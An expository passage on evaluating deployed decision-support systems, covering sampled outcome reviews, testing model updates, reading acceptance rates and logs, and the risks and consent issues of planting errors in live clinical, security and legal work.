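To collect **sampled outcomes**, reviewers check what happened in a random selection of cases, including those where the user accepted the advice. Outcome records alone can make a good system seem to get worse. Suppose it correctly warns that 100 patients will deteriorate without treatment, and doctors treat 60 of them in time. Only 40 deteriorate, so the records make 60 of the warnings look false. If the developer retrains the model on these records, the model may learn to stop warning about such patients. Reviewers therefore need to check what treatment followed each warning.

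Software updates need separate tests. In an example from Fosset and colleagues, a sepsis model becomes unreliable for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital switches off its alerts for that group, engineers correct the model, and the new version runs silently for seven days before going back into use. Seven days may be enough to find a technical fault but not to measure accuracy. If ten patients develop sepsis that week and the model detects nine, its true detection rate could be from about 55% to nearly 100%. The hospital should also run the new version on a fixed set of old cases, and repeat the test with seeded errors if the new version makes different mistakes from the old one.

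A rising acceptance rate can be good or bad news. The table shows 1,000 pieces of advice at launch and two possible situations six months later.

| | At launch | Later, with a better system | Later, with less scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 765 of 850 (90%) | 846 of 940 (90%) | 782 of 850 (92%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 45 of 150 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 82 of 150 (55%) |
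| All advice accepted | 81% | 86% | 86% |

The acceptance rate is the same in both later situations, but users accept 18 wrong recommendations in one and 82 in the other. To find out which situation has occurred, reviewers can judge a random sample of 200 cases without seeing the advice or the user's decision. They should find about 12 cases with wrong advice if the system has improved, and about 30 if it hasn't. They can then count how many of these wrong recommendations users accepted.

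The logs are weaker evidence. A jump in acceptance on the day of an update suggests that the update caused it, while a slow rise with no update suggests less scrutiny or easier cases. Shorter reading times could reflect either less scrutiny or more practice. If acceptance rises only towards the end of a shift, and the cases are similar to earlier ones, tiredness is a likely cause.

### Planting errors in live work

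Festor and colleagues' simulation used a mannequin, so its unsafe doses could not harm a patient. Planting errors in live work would be more realistic, because people in a simulation know that they are being tested. Airport security software does something similar. It adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener soon after each one that it was a test.

A wrong dose is harder to take back. Suppose a hospital plants 100 wrong dose recommendations to test whether doctors notice, and they catch 60. The software must then cancel the other 40 orders before they harm patients, but a doctor may already have given the instruction by phone. Planted errors may also lead users to dismiss real errors as tests, or to doubt correct advice.

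Consent is another difficulty. Vasey and colleagues' experts agreed that users are study participants, so researchers might be expected to seek their consent. Staff can agree in advance to be shown errors at unannounced times, but this will probably make them more alert, so they will catch more errors than they normally would. Patients would have to agree to their doctor receiving false advice about them, and few have a reason to.

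A safer test is to put old cases with known answers, such as a past scan under an invented name, into the normal work list. No patient's treatment depends on the result, and the user still reads the scan during an ordinary shift. The hospital should use few of these cases, because each takes time from a real patient, and should remove them from the records afterwards. A law firm can plant a false citation in a copy of a finished brief, but should not plant one in a brief that a lawyer is about to file. Courts should use only closed files, because a false statement about a defendant could influence a judge even after someone has corrected it.
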